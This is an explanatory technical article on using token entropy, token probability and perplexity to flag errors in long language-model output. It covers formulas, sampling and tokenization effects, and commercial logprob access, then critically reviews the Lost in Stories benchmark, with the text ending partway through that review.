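# Token-level entropy, probability and perplexity as early-warning signals for errors in long language-model output

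## How a language model's probabilities could reveal its errors

Entropy, token probability and perplexity measure how a language model distributes probability over the words it could write next. Researchers use them to look for possible errors in long model-written text. They take little extra computation because the model already computes the underlying probabilities in order to write. People often conflate three claims about these measures, but evidence for the weakest does not establish the other two. The weakest claim is that erroneous text has higher uncertainty on average than the text around it. A stronger claim is that uncertainty identifies individual errors. The strongest is that uncertainty rises before an error appears, early enough for someone to prevent it.

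### Writing one token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it uses all the text so far, including its own output, to compute a score (a "logit") for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1, by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The system picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process, so each token it picks becomes part of the context for all later ones. No step in this process checks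 the token against the facts.

Always picking the most probable token makes text generic and repetitive, so most systems sample, drawing each token at random according to the probabilities. The vocabulary holds tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely in a given place, but together they come up often enough to make text sampled from the full distribution incoherent. Three settings can reduce this problem. Temperature divides every score by a constant before the softmax, so a value below 1 sharpens the distribution (at 0.5, "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59) and a value above 1 flattens it. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced it as "nucleus sampling".

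Because each token is drawn at random, the model may produce one to which it assigned a low probability. The spread of the distribution and the probability of the chosen token are therefore separate measurements.

### What the signals measure, and why they might track errors

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability at one position, before a token is drawn. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) uses the example of a sentence about whether the Bank of Canada will raise, cut or hold interest rates. If the model gives "raise" 0.6, "cut" 0.3 and "hold" 0.1, the entropy is about 1.3 bits. If one option had 0.9 and the others shared the rest equally, it would be about 0.6 bits. Token probability is the probability the model gave to the token it actually wrote. In the first case, it is 0.6 if the model wrote "raise" and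 0.1 if it wrote "hold", although the entropy is the same. Perplexity averages how improbable the written tokens were over a stretch of text and expresses the result as a number of equally likely options. A perplexity of 4 corresponds to a choice among four equally probable tokens at every step.

One reason to expect these numbers to track errors is that models sometimes guess facts they haven't learned. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday from patterns in language, so if it never learned the date, it can only spread its probability over many dates. That wide spread means high entropy, and whichever date the model draws will probably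 be wrong. Kalai and colleagues also derive a lower limit on such errors. If a fifth of the birthday facts in the training data occur exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about a fifth of birthday facts wrong.

Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, also gives a reason to take the size of the probabilities seriously. At each position, the model is penalised by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) considers a model that is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. Shifting some probability away from its favoured answers would lower its penalty, and the paper argues that training should already have made such an easy improvement. A model with no such improvements left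 to make is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% probability are correct.

Later training weakens this argument. Most people use models that have gone through instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open models before and after instruction tuning on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. They measured the average gap between the probability a model assigned to an answer and how often such answers were right. Tuning, together with the usual chat format, raised that gap by an average of 15.8 percentage points, although accuracy improved. The gap grew from about 6 points to 11 for Llama 3.1 70B, and from 6 to 42 for Gemma 3 4B. Nakkiran and colleagues found that models were also poorly calibrated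 when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), a study of mathematical question answering, attributes unreliable raw probabilities to the training goal, which is to predict the next token rather than to estimate whether a finished response is correct.

An alarm can work even if the model is poorly calibrated, as long as the model is more uncertain about errors than about correct text. Suppose a model gives 0.99 to its correct names and 0.95 to its invented ones. It is badly overconfident, but a threshold of 0.97 would separate the two perfectly. The alarm fails when the model gives a false statement the same high probability as a true one, or when the uncertainty comes from harmless choices of wording.

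### Kinds of error

Researchers usually call false facts, such as the invented birthdays, hallucinations. The term also covers statements that aren't supported by a source the model was given. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Gumaan, 2025) distinguishes summaries that contradict their source from summaries that add claims not found in it. An example of the first is a summary that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome when the article puts it in Paris. An example of the second is a summary that adds the claim that Paris has Europe's largest rainforest.

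A consistency error is a conflict with something earlier in the same text. In one story from *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a hospital file gives a patient's name as Michael Johnson, and moments later his identification card reads Robert Wilson. The second name is wrong only because it conflicts with the first, and a model could write "Robert" there without giving it an unusually low probability.

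A model can make an error in its reasoning and still reach the right conclusion. Pesaranghader and Li describe a model that rightly rejects a mortgage application but cites a ratio limit of 0.7 when the guidelines set it at 0.6. Someone who checks only final answers would count this as a success, even though an alarm on the "7" would be correct.

A model can also fail by repeating itself endlessly, even if no single statement is false. Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large continue a news story about unicorns using beam search, a method that looks for a highly probable continuation, and the text got stuck repeating the name of a Mexican university. They also found that a phrase usually becomes more probable each time it recurs, which reinforces the loop. Uncertainty falls as this failure develops, so *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026), a study of loops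 in three open models, reverses the usual signals and treats unusually low uncertainty as the sign of trouble.

### Earlier history: confidence in single words

Engineers first worked on a narrower version of the problem in speech recognition, where a word in a transcript either matches what the speaker said or does not. In the late 1990s Gillick, Ito and Young, in *A Probabilistic Approach to Confidence Estimation and Evaluation*, defined confidence as the probability that a recognised word is correct. They expected recognisers to keep making mistakes and wanted "some notion of where they may lie". Their estimate combined five measurements, of which the most informative was usually the number of the recogniser's 100 best transcripts that had the same word in the same place. Ueffing and Ney (2007), in *Word-Level Confidence Estimation for Machine Translation*, applied the approach to translation.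 In its simplest form, their method added up the probabilities of all candidate translations with a given word in a given position, then compared the total with a threshold set on separate data to tag the word as correct or incorrect. The tags showed human editors what to check. In more recent work on speech, *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR* (2026) predicts a word's confidence partly from the scores of the words after it. This helps in correcting a finished transcript, but those later scores aren't available to a monitor that must act while a model is still writing.

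### Why length makes it harder

Ueffing and Ney wanted scores for single words because a faulty sentence often has correct parts. In a document of several thousand words, nearly everything may be correct. Li and colleagues asked models for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and used another model to search them for contradictions. Contradictions increased roughly in line with length but were sparse. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, averaged 0.37 per story of about 8,900 words, and GPT-5 with reasoning averaged 0.09 per story of about 9,050 words. The automated search may have missed some, but an editor told only that such a story contains an error would still have to search thousands of correct words to find it.

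Averaging a signal over the whole text has the same drawback, and it can also hide the error. If the ten tokens of an invented name have 3 bits of entropy each and the other 990 tokens in the answer average 1 bit, the average for the whole answer is only 1.02 bits. Pesaranghader and Li make a related point about a more elaborate measure, which samples several answers and compares their meanings. They note that it gives only one figure for a long answer, so a user who wants to locate a false claim must first break the answer into separate facts and test each one.

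Researchers disagree about how the risk of error builds up over a long text. In a common pessimistic model, every token has the same independent chance of error. At 1% per token, a 100-token text has only a 37% chance of containing no mistakes, and a long report has almost no chance. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues instead that risk is concentrated in a few key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, while grammar and context largely determine the rest. It cites a measurement in which about 9% of tokens in natural text depended strongly on distant context. Its model is a synthesis of other people's findings, and no one has yet fitted it to benchmark data. If the model is roughly right, a monitor needs to watch only a few positions but has little time to catch an error at each, because the paper expects the text after a wrong key token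 to stay fluent and consistent with the mistake.

### Judging, detecting and warning

De Negri and colleagues separate three jobs a monitor can do. Response classification judges the finished text as a whole. Failure detection raises an alarm once a failure has begun, and early warning raises one before the failure's first token, which they call its onset. If a loop begins at token 600 of a response, an alarm at token 650 is a detection and an alarm at token 550 is an early warning. Classification is enough to decide which answers a person should review. Detection can cut a loop short or send a dubious name to a fact-checker before the next paragraph builds on it. Only early warning lets a system stop, steer or resample the text before the failure begins.

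### Scoring an alarm

Imagine 1,000 sentences from long answers, of which 20 are wrong. The base rate of errors is 2%. An alarm goes off whenever a sentence's average entropy passes some threshold, with these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sentences | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Correct sentences | 98 | 882 | 980 |

Recall is the share of errors that the alarm catches, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct sentences that set it off, here 98 of 980, or 10%. Precision is the share of alarms raised by wrong sentences, here 15 of 113, or about 13%. If 200 of the 1,000 sentences were wrong and the alarm kept the same recall and false-alarm rate, precision would be 65%, even though the alarm would be no better at telling wrong sentences from right ones.

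Accuracy, the share of all classifications that are correct, is a poor measure of an alarm when errors are rare. This alarm is right on about 90% of the sentences, but one that never went off would be right on 98%. De Negri and colleagues had the same problem with loops. Only a few percent of responses degenerated, so an alarm that never went off would have looked highly accurate.

Recall, precision and the false-alarm rate all change with the threshold. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises the signal across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen error scores higher than a randomly chosen non-error, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In the example, pairing each of the 20 wrong sentences with each of the 980 correct ones gives 19,600 pairs. If the wrong sentence has the higher entropy in 16,660 of them, the AUROC is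 0.85. A higher average entropy for errors doesn't guarantee a high AUROC, because three or four extremely uncertain errors can pull up the mean for all 20 while the rest have entropy similar to that of correct sentences.

AUROC does not depend on the base rate, so it can be high even when precision is as poor as in the table. When the unit is a whole response, AUROC also does not reflect when an alarm occurs, so an alarm deep inside a loop counts the same as one that came before the loop began.

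## Computing the three signals

An AUROC or false-alarm rate describes a signal computed in a particular way. Two teams can both report "entropy" but use different logarithm bases, numbers of candidate tokens or models, so a threshold that works for one may be useless to the other.

### Formulas and units

Let p(v) be the probability of token v in the next-token distribution at one position. The entropy there is

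H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the model then writes the token y, the token probability is p(y). The surprisal, which is large when the token was improbable, is

s = −log p(y)

Entropy is therefore the average surprisal of all the candidates, each weighted by its probability. Perplexity applies to a span of N tokens, such as a name, a sentence or a whole answer:

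perplexity = exp((s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N), with each s in nats

The base of the logarithm sets the unit. Base 2 gives bits and the natural logarithm gives nats, with one nat equal to about 1.44 bits. Commercial interfaces usually return natural logarithms of probabilities, which developers call "logprobs". A returned value of −3.91 means a probability of 0.02, or a surprisal of 3.91 nats or 5.64 bits. Perplexity is the same in either unit, as long as the exponential uses the same base as the logarithm, but an entropy threshold has to be converted. If someone chose a threshold of 2 bits and the software computes entropy in nats, the alarm won't trigger until entropy reaches 2.89 bits.

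Entropy can't exceed the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is 16.6 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Surprisal has no upper limit, and perplexity is never below 1. Token probability and surprisal give the same ranking of single tokens by how likely they are to be errors, so they have the same AUROC. The same is true of perplexity and average surprisal over a span. Entropy can rank tokens differently because it also depends on how the model distributed probability among the tokens it didn't generate.

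Two small distributions over four tokens show the difference:

| | Distribution A | Distribution B |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.90, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 |
| Entropy | 0.62 bits | 1.85 bits |
| Surprisal of the most probable token | 0.15 bits | 1.32 bits |
| Surprisal of the least probable token | 5.64 bits | 3.32 bits |

Probability is much more concentrated in A than in B, so A has lower entropy. But a system that samples from A will write the last token about once in 50 times. That token has a surprisal of 5.64 bits, while the entropy is still only 0.62 bits, so a monitor that tracks only entropy would miss it. In B, the model may write the most likely token, which has a surprisal of only 1.32 bits. Three other tokens share 60% of the probability, so entropy is the better sign of the model's uncertainty.

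The signals also become available at different times. The system can compute entropy before it chooses a token, so it could pause at that point. It can compute surprisal only after choosing the token, but it could still discard the token before showing it to anyone.

### Two averages called perplexity

Suppose a span has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. Their surprisals are 0.11, 0.92 and 2.30 nats, which average 1.11, and the exponential of that average is a perplexity of 3.03. Another method averages 1/p across the tokens, so 1.11, 2.5 and 10 give 4.54. Researchers have called both results perplexity, but only 3.03 fits the standard definition.

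The mean of 1/p is never smaller than the true perplexity, and the two can rank spans differently. For a span of three tokens with probability 0.25 each, both equal 4. This even span is more suspicious than the uneven one by true perplexity (4 against 3.03) but less suspicious by the mean of 1/p (4 against 4.54).

The gap widens when a span contains a very improbable token. In a 100-token passage with one token at 0.0001 and the rest at almost 1, the perplexity is about 1.10 and the mean of 1/p is about 101. If the mean of 1/p is reported as "perplexity", a single improbable token could therefore make the value for an error passage very high. Anyone comparing published figures needs to check which formula produced them.

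### How sampling settings change the signals

If a system samples at temperature 1 with no truncation, it draws each token with the same probability that the entropy formula uses to weight that token. Over a long text, average surprisal is then close to average entropy, and perplexity is close to the exponential of average entropy in nats. The signals therefore provide much the same information when averaged over a long text, although they can differ sharply at a single token.

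This match depends on sampling from the same distribution that the monitor measures. Let p be the measured distribution and q the distribution from which the system draws. The expected surprisal is then

−Σ q(v) log p(v) = H(q) + D(q‖p)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far q departs from p. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 sharpens the probabilities in B to 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03, with these effects:

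| For distribution B, in bits | Sampling at temperature 1 | Sampling at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy, measured before temperature | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| Expected surprisal, measured before temperature | 1.85 | 1.65 |
| Entropy, measured after temperature | 1.85 | 1.56 |
| Expected surprisal, measured after temperature | 1.85 | 1.56 |

Lowering the temperature does not change entropy measured before temperature is applied, because the model's original scores stay the same. Expected surprisal measured from those scores falls because the system picks probable tokens more often. If the monitor measures both signals after temperature is applied, they match again, but at a lower level.

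A lower temperature also changes which errors surprisal can reveal. In A, the chance of drawing the last token falls from one in 50 at temperature 1 to about one in 2,000 at 0.5. If the system always picks the most probable token, it never draws an unlikely one by chance, so the remaining errors are all tokens that the model ranked first. Their surprisal, measured before temperature is applied, can never exceed the entropy at the same position.

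Truncation also lowers entropy. With top-p set to 0.95, only the first two tokens of A remain. Their rescaled probabilities are 0.947 and 0.053, and the entropy drops from 0.62 to 0.30 bits. The drop varies by position, since the same setting keeps all four tokens of B and leaves its entropy unchanged. Li and colleagues measured entropy in stories under a temperature of 0.7 with both top-k and top-p truncation, so their values are not directly comparable with entropies from the full distribution.

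For most alarms, the distribution before temperature and truncation is the safer choice, because changing the sampling settings doesn't change its values for the same text. The distribution after temperature and truncation gives the actual chance of drawing each token. But when it is used to score text from elsewhere, any token outside the truncated set has zero probability and therefore infinite surprisal.

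Developers can't always choose the sampling distribution. By default, DeepSeek's current models write out their reasoning before they answer. According to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, temperature and top-p have no effect in this mode, and setting them doesn't produce an error. A developer who sets temperature to 0 and assumes it took effect could misread the relationship between surprisal and entropy.

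### Estimating entropy from a few candidates

Anyone running an open model can compute entropy exactly by summing over the full vocabulary. Interfaces that return probabilities typically give them only for the chosen token and a limited number of the most probable candidates. These are enough to compute surprisal and perplexity exactly, but only to estimate entropy.

Kaltchenko (2025), in *Entropy Heat-Mapping*, faced this problem when using GPT-4o to transcribe scanned pages of mathematics. The interface gave him the k most probable tokens at each position. He put all the remaining probability into a single "tail" and treated it as one more token:

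Ĥ = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + p_k log₂ p_k) − p_tail log₂ p_tail

This estimate can't be higher than the true entropy, because merging several outcomes into one removes uncertainty about which of them occurred. It falls short by the tail's probability multiplied by the entropy within the tail. For B with k = 2, the estimate is 1.57 bits. The tail has a probability of 0.3 and the entropy within its two tokens is 0.92 bits, so the estimate is 0.28 bits below the true entropy of 1.85 bits.

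Leaving out the tail would give 1.05 bits, and rescaling the two visible probabilities to add up to 1 would give 0.99. Both methods also underestimate entropy, by different amounts, so switching between them requires a new threshold.

Kaltchenko found that 5 or 10 candidates were often enough, and he asked for more on the next request if the tail held over 0.1 of the probability. A tail of 0.1 spread evenly over 100,000 tokens would still make the entropy estimate about 1.7 bits too low.

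The error in this estimate can be greatest where the model is most uncertain. If 1,000 tokens are equally probable, as might roughly happen when a model has to guess an obscure surname, the true entropy is almost 10 bits. If only five of those tokens are visible, they hold 0.5% of the probability and the tail holds the other 99.5%. The formula treats the tail as one nearly certain outcome and gives an estimate of 0.06 bits, which makes the model look confident. A monitor can guard against this by also treating a large tail as a warning.

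### Which model computes the probabilities

The model that wrote the text is the natural choice for computing the signals, since its probabilities cover the tokens it could have chosen instead. If those probabilities aren't available, a developer can feed the text to another model and record the probability it assigns to each token. The result measures how unlikely the text is under the second model, which may encode more or less knowledge than the first.

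Suppose a large model correctly names a small village and gives the name a probability of 0.9. A small scoring model that has never encountered the village might give the name 0.001 and raise a false alarm. If the large model instead gives a wrong name a high probability, a scoring model that has learned the right one could give the wrong name a low probability and expose the error. A scoring model can therefore catch errors that the large model's own probabilities miss, but its surprisal can be high either because the text is wrong or because the scoring model lacks the relevant information.

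The scorer also needs the same context as the writer. Without the user's question, the system's instructions or a source document, it may assign a low probability to a name that the context supports. The same can happen when the writer's output depends on a calculation in hidden reasoning that the scorer never receives. If the two models divide words into tokens differently, their token scores do not line up, so any comparison has to use words or longer spans.

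A developer can save the token probabilities while the model generates the text or recompute them afterward. To recompute them, the developer gives the same model the prompt and the finished text, and a single pass produces the next-token distribution at every position. Each distribution still depends only on earlier tokens, so the values should match the originals apart from small rounding differences.

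Recomputing the signals later can give different values because the input may not match the original. A program that saved only the text has to tokenize it again, and may split 1234 into "123" and "4" where the model wrote "12" and "34". A missing system instruction or an updated model would also change the values. Saving the token identifiers, the full prompt and the model version avoids most of these problems. Recomputing is useful for research on finished texts, but a live monitor needs the values while the model is writing.

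### What commercial interfaces return

By the end of 2026, several major commercial interfaces did not return token probabilities for their newest models, particularly models that reason before answering.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log probabilities unless they set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have that setting, so developers can't get token probabilities from them. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) confirms this for Astra, released on 3 September. Developers can request log probabilities from GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna if they set reasoning effort to "none".

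OpenAI's interface accepts requests for up to 20 candidates per token, but some models have returned fewer. Developers in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* tested several GPT-5 models with reasoning off. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the log probability of the chosen token but gave a server error when a developer requested two or more candidates. GPT-5.1 returned five. Another developer later got 20 from GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 mini still failed. During such a fault, a monitor can compute surprisal and perplexity but cannot estimate entropy.

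Google added log probabilities to Vertex AI, its cloud service for developers, in 2025. *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* describes a setting that returns between 1 and 20 candidates. But on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that those two models returned no log probabilities, although Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. A reply confirmed that this was intentional for all 3.x models. Access through older models may not be dependable either, since a developer in another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, wrote that version 2.5 had also stopped returning them.

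xAI offers up to eight candidates for its older models. xAI's *Chat Completions* lists the feature as unsupported from Grok 4.20 onwards. Anthropic provides an interface that lets developers use software written for OpenAI's models with Claude. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, this interface ignores requests for log probabilities and always leaves the field empty.

Some of these failures are easy to overlook. xAI's newer models ignore the request without returning an error. In the OpenAI forum post *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer reported that the model returned an empty list whenever it had to answer in a fixed data format, although the same request worked for ordinary text. A monitor should record an empty field as a missing signal. If it treats the field as an absence of uncertainty, it will stop working without warning.

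Services that host open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, tend to offer more access. LangChain, a software library for building applications on language models, has settings for how many log probabilities the hosting services Fireworks and Together return for each token. Spring, a Java framework, has equivalent settings for DeepSeek's own service. DeepSeek does not list log probabilities among the settings unsupported in its thinking mode, but the service still may not return them for reasoning.

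To compute exact entropy, a developer generally has to run an open-weight model directly. This is one reason why much of the research uses small open models, and why its results may not carry over to the commercial models most people use.

### Scoring a span

The formulas for entropy and surprisal give one number per token, but an editor or fact-checker usually needs a score for a name, a claim or a sentence. Simple methods average the token values or select one of them, while more elaborate methods weight tokens by their meaning or context.

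Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, computed several scores for answers to multi-step arithmetic problems. These were the highest entropy in the answer, the average entropy over the whole answer and over its first 20 tokens, the average surprisal, and the average gap between the probabilities of the top two candidates. A small gap means the two are almost equally likely. The gap is 0.85 in A and 0.1 in B.

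Their remaining score, minimum confidence, is calculated by taking the probability of the most probable token at each position, whether or not the model wrote that token, and then finding the lowest of these values. The name is therefore misleading for anyone interested in what the model wrote. If the model draws the last token of A, the value for that position is 0.90, although the written token's probability is 0.02. The two are equal only when the model writes the most probable token.

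The choice of score can decide which passage raises an alarm. In the following example, one five-token span contains a doubtful date, and another has correct content that the model could have worded in several ways:

| Score | Doubtful date | Open wording |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.95, 0.90, 0.05, 0.98, 0.95 | 0.5 for all five |
| Average surprisal | 0.93 bits | 1.00 bits |
| Perplexity | 1.91 | 2.00 |
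| Maximum surprisal | 4.32 bits | 1.00 bits |
| Minimum token probability | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Surprisal of the first token | 0.07 bits | 1.00 bits |

Average surprisal and perplexity are slightly higher for the harmless wording, because the four predictable tokens around the date lower the average there. Maximum surprisal and minimum token probability both flag the date. They always select the same token, because the least probable token has the highest surprisal.

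The maximum tends to rise with span length because longer spans have more chances to contain an unusual token. If 1% of harmless tokens exceed a threshold independently of one another, about 10% of ten-token spans will be flagged, compared with 63% of hundred-token spans. A comparison between short names and long sentences could therefore mainly reflect length. The maximum also can't distinguish a single unusual token from a run of them.

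Scoring only the first token makes sense when that token determines the rest. Once a model has written the first part of a surname, the remaining parts may be almost certain, and including them in an average would weaken the signal. The first token is also the earliest evidence about the span. But in the example above, its surprisal is only 0.07 bits, because the doubtful part comes later. An average over an answer's first 20 tokens has the same limitation, since it can't reveal a mistake on the second page.

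All these scores assume that someone has already marked where the span begins and ends. A live monitor doesn't know where an error will start, so it can use a sliding window instead, which averages the signal over a fixed number of tokens and moves forward one token at a time. For a window of W tokens starting at position i, Kaltchenko used

A_i = (H_i + H_{i+1} + … + H_{i+W−1}) / W

At each step, the program adds the entropy of the token entering the window and subtracts that of the token leaving it, so each token takes the same small amount of compute however wide the window is.

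He tried several window widths on the transcribed pages. With W = 1, a single mistake sometimes set off several alarms. With W = 20, one window could cover unrelated mistakes, such as a missing brace in one equation and a wrong Greek letter in the next. He settled on W = 10. The best width for prose could be quite different, because a wrong date may occupy one or two tokens while a contradiction may run through a whole sentence.

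Averaging over a window can also hide a short spike. If one token has an entropy of 5 bits and the nine around it have 0.5 bits each, the window's average is 0.95 bits. A window of ten tokens at 1 bit each would score higher, even though it contains no spike.

The position of the window also affects timing. Kaltchenko analysed each page after GPT-4o had finished it, and his formula labels a window by its first token, so a high value at position 100 may come from a token at position 109. If a study treated position 100 as the time of the alarm, it would seem to predict an error nine tokens early using evidence from the error itself. A live monitor has to use a window that ends at the current token. A single spike will then keep the average raised for ten tokens, even if the values drop again immediately afterwards.

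### How words and numbers split into tokens

Every one of these scores depends on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. The tokenizer matters a great deal for numbers, where factual errors are common. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) compared how models split numbers. Llama 2 and Mistral's 2023 model used a separate token for each digit. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split long numbers into groups of three from the left, so 11831536 became "118", "315" and "36". GPT-3 split numbers irregularly, depending on how often each string of digits had appeared in the text used to build the tokenizer, so 710 was a single token but 711 was not.

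If a model gives the year 1947 a total probability of 0.1 and the year is one token, its surprisal is 3.32 bits. If each digit is a token, the probabilities might be 0.99, 0.95, 0.2 and 0.53, which multiply to about 0.1. The total surprisal is still about 3.3 bits, but the average per token is only 0.83 bits and the highest is 2.32. The surprisal of the first digit is almost zero, since most years in recent history begin with 1.

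Adding up the surprisals avoids this problem because it recovers the probability of the whole sequence. However, the sum grows with length, so a long, correct chemical name could look worse than a short, wrong one. Averaging makes words that split into many predictable pieces look better. A fair test would therefore compare errors with correct spans of the same type and similar length.

An experiment by Singh and Strouse shows that a score based only on the first token can miss a numerical error. They asked a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 to add numbers of seven to nine digits. When the correct answer had more digits than either number being added, the model was right only about 8% of the time. In nearly all of its wrong answers, the first three digits were correct and the fourth was wrong. Since the tokenizer grouped digits in threes, the first token in those answers was right and the error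 began at the second.

Grouping digits into one token also limits how precisely an alarm can locate an error. If a model writes "315" as one token, a low probability applies to all three digits together and doesn't show which one is doubtful. With one token per digit, the monitor could point to the doubtful digit.

Small changes in formatting can move token boundaries. When Singh and Strouse put commas in the numbers, GPT-3.5 had to group the digits from the right, as people usually do, and its accuracy on their main set of problems rose from 75.6% to 97.8%. The commas changed both the error rate and the tokens a monitor would score, so a threshold set on plain numbers may not suit numbers with commas.

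Different tokenizers also make raw perplexities hard to compare across models. If one model writes a word as a single token with probability 0.25, its perplexity for the word is 4. If another writes it as two tokens with probability 0.5 each, its perplexity is 2, although both models gave the word the same total probability. Dividing the total surprisal by the number of words or characters, instead of tokens, removes this difference.

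## Comparing erroneous passages with the whole text in generated stories

In March 2026 Li and colleagues published *Lost in Stories*, which directly compares a model's uncertainty in contradictory passages with its uncertainty over the whole text. *Lost in Stories* mainly presents ConStory-Bench, a benchmark that measures how often models contradict themselves in long fiction. Li and colleagues scored more than 30 systems for contradictions but measured uncertainty in only two, both fairly small open models. They concluded that entropy can serve as an early-warning signal.

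### How the benchmark finds contradictions

Li and colleagues used OpenAI's o4-mini to turn stories and writing requests from seven public collections into 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. In 751 of these, a model has to write a story from a minimal setup, such as a dog who has lived on table scraps and must switch to a strict diet. In another 432 it has to continue an opening, in 422 expand an outline, and in 395 fill in the plot between a given beginning and end.

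The benchmark sorts contradictions into five categories with 19 subtypes:

| Category | Example from a generated story |
|---|---|
| Timeline and plot logic | A label dates a donation to 1983, but a character remembers it from the late 1970s |
| Characterisation | A narrator has hitchhiked for ten years, then for "about six" |
| World-building and setting | A lady in Victorian London takes out an iPhone |
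| Factual and detail consistency | Dorian's blue eyes later become emerald |
| Narrative and style | A third-person scene turns into first person within a paragraph |

An automated checker, also built on o4-mini, searches each story for these errors using separate instructions for each category. It extracts suspicious sentences, compares them in pairs and labels each pair consistent or contradictory. For every contradiction, it records both quotations, their positions and an explanation.

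Errors were most common in factual details and timelines. In most models, stories written from a minimal setup had the most contradictions per word. Factual errors tended to occur alongside characterisation errors (r = 0.304) and world-building errors (r = 0.255), while errors of narrative and style had almost no correlation with the other types.

To validate the checker, the team had a larger Qwen model write 200 stories containing 1,000 planted errors, 200 in each category. The checker reported 622 errors, 550 of which matched planted ones, giving a precision of 0.884 and a recall of 0.550. Recall was highest for factual details, at 0.625, and lowest for narrative and style, at 0.350. Two professional web novelists read the same stories and found far fewer errors, an average of 138.5 in the results table and 171 in the accompanying text. They earned $1 per story and finished all 200 within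 two days, so their results are weak evidence of what a careful reader could find.

The checker's reports determine which passages count as errors, so its mistakes affect the uncertainty comparison. It made 72 reports that matched no planted error, or 0.36 per story. The two models in the uncertainty analysis averaged roughly 0.8 and 0.6 reported errors per story, so if false reports were as common there, about half of the "error content" would be sound text. This estimate is pessimistic because some of the 72 may have been real contradictions that nobody planted. The checker also reported only 0.09 errors per story for GPT-5, so its false reports must be rarer on some texts. Mislabelling sound text as error would probably shrink the measured difference, so the true difference could be larger.

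### The uncertainty figures

The two models were Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token. Li and colleagues chose them because they are open, made enough errors to study and required a manageable amount of computation to measure entropy. Both wrote much shorter stories than requested, averaging 4,919 words for the 4B model and 2,968 for the 30B model. The smaller model had fewer contradictions per 10,000 words (1.69 versus 2.13).

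The sampling settings were a temperature of 0.7, top-k of 20 and top-p of 0.95. The team computed entropy over the most probable candidates at each position, averaged it over each passage, and compared error content with the whole text:

| Signal | Model | Whole text | Error content | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (bits) | Qwen3-4B | 1.0734 | 1.2799 | +19.24% |
| Entropy (bits) | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.1438 | 1.2814 | +12.03% |
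| Token probability | Qwen3-4B | 0.7097 | 0.6530 | −7.99% |
| Token probability | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.6895 | 0.6522 | −5.41% |
| Perplexity | Qwen3-4B | 1.8566 | 1.9596 | +5.55% |
| Perplexity | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.8875 | 1.9354 | +2.54% |

All six differences indicate greater uncertainty in the error content. Li and colleagues infer that "the model does not err unknowingly" and that it chooses wrongly more often when it is less certain. They recommend that a writing system run a check whenever local entropy passes a threshold, and they describe the agreement among the three signals as evidence of a reliable early warning. But all three come from the same next-token distributions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent measurements would be. The study also didn't choose a threshold or test an alarm.

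### Why entropy and perplexity disagree

The entropy and perplexity figures do not match as they should. For the 30B model, an average entropy of 1.1438 bits corresponds to 2^1.1438 ≈ 2.21 equally likely options, but the reported perplexity of the same text is only 1.89. For the 4B model, the corresponding figures are 2.10 and 1.86.

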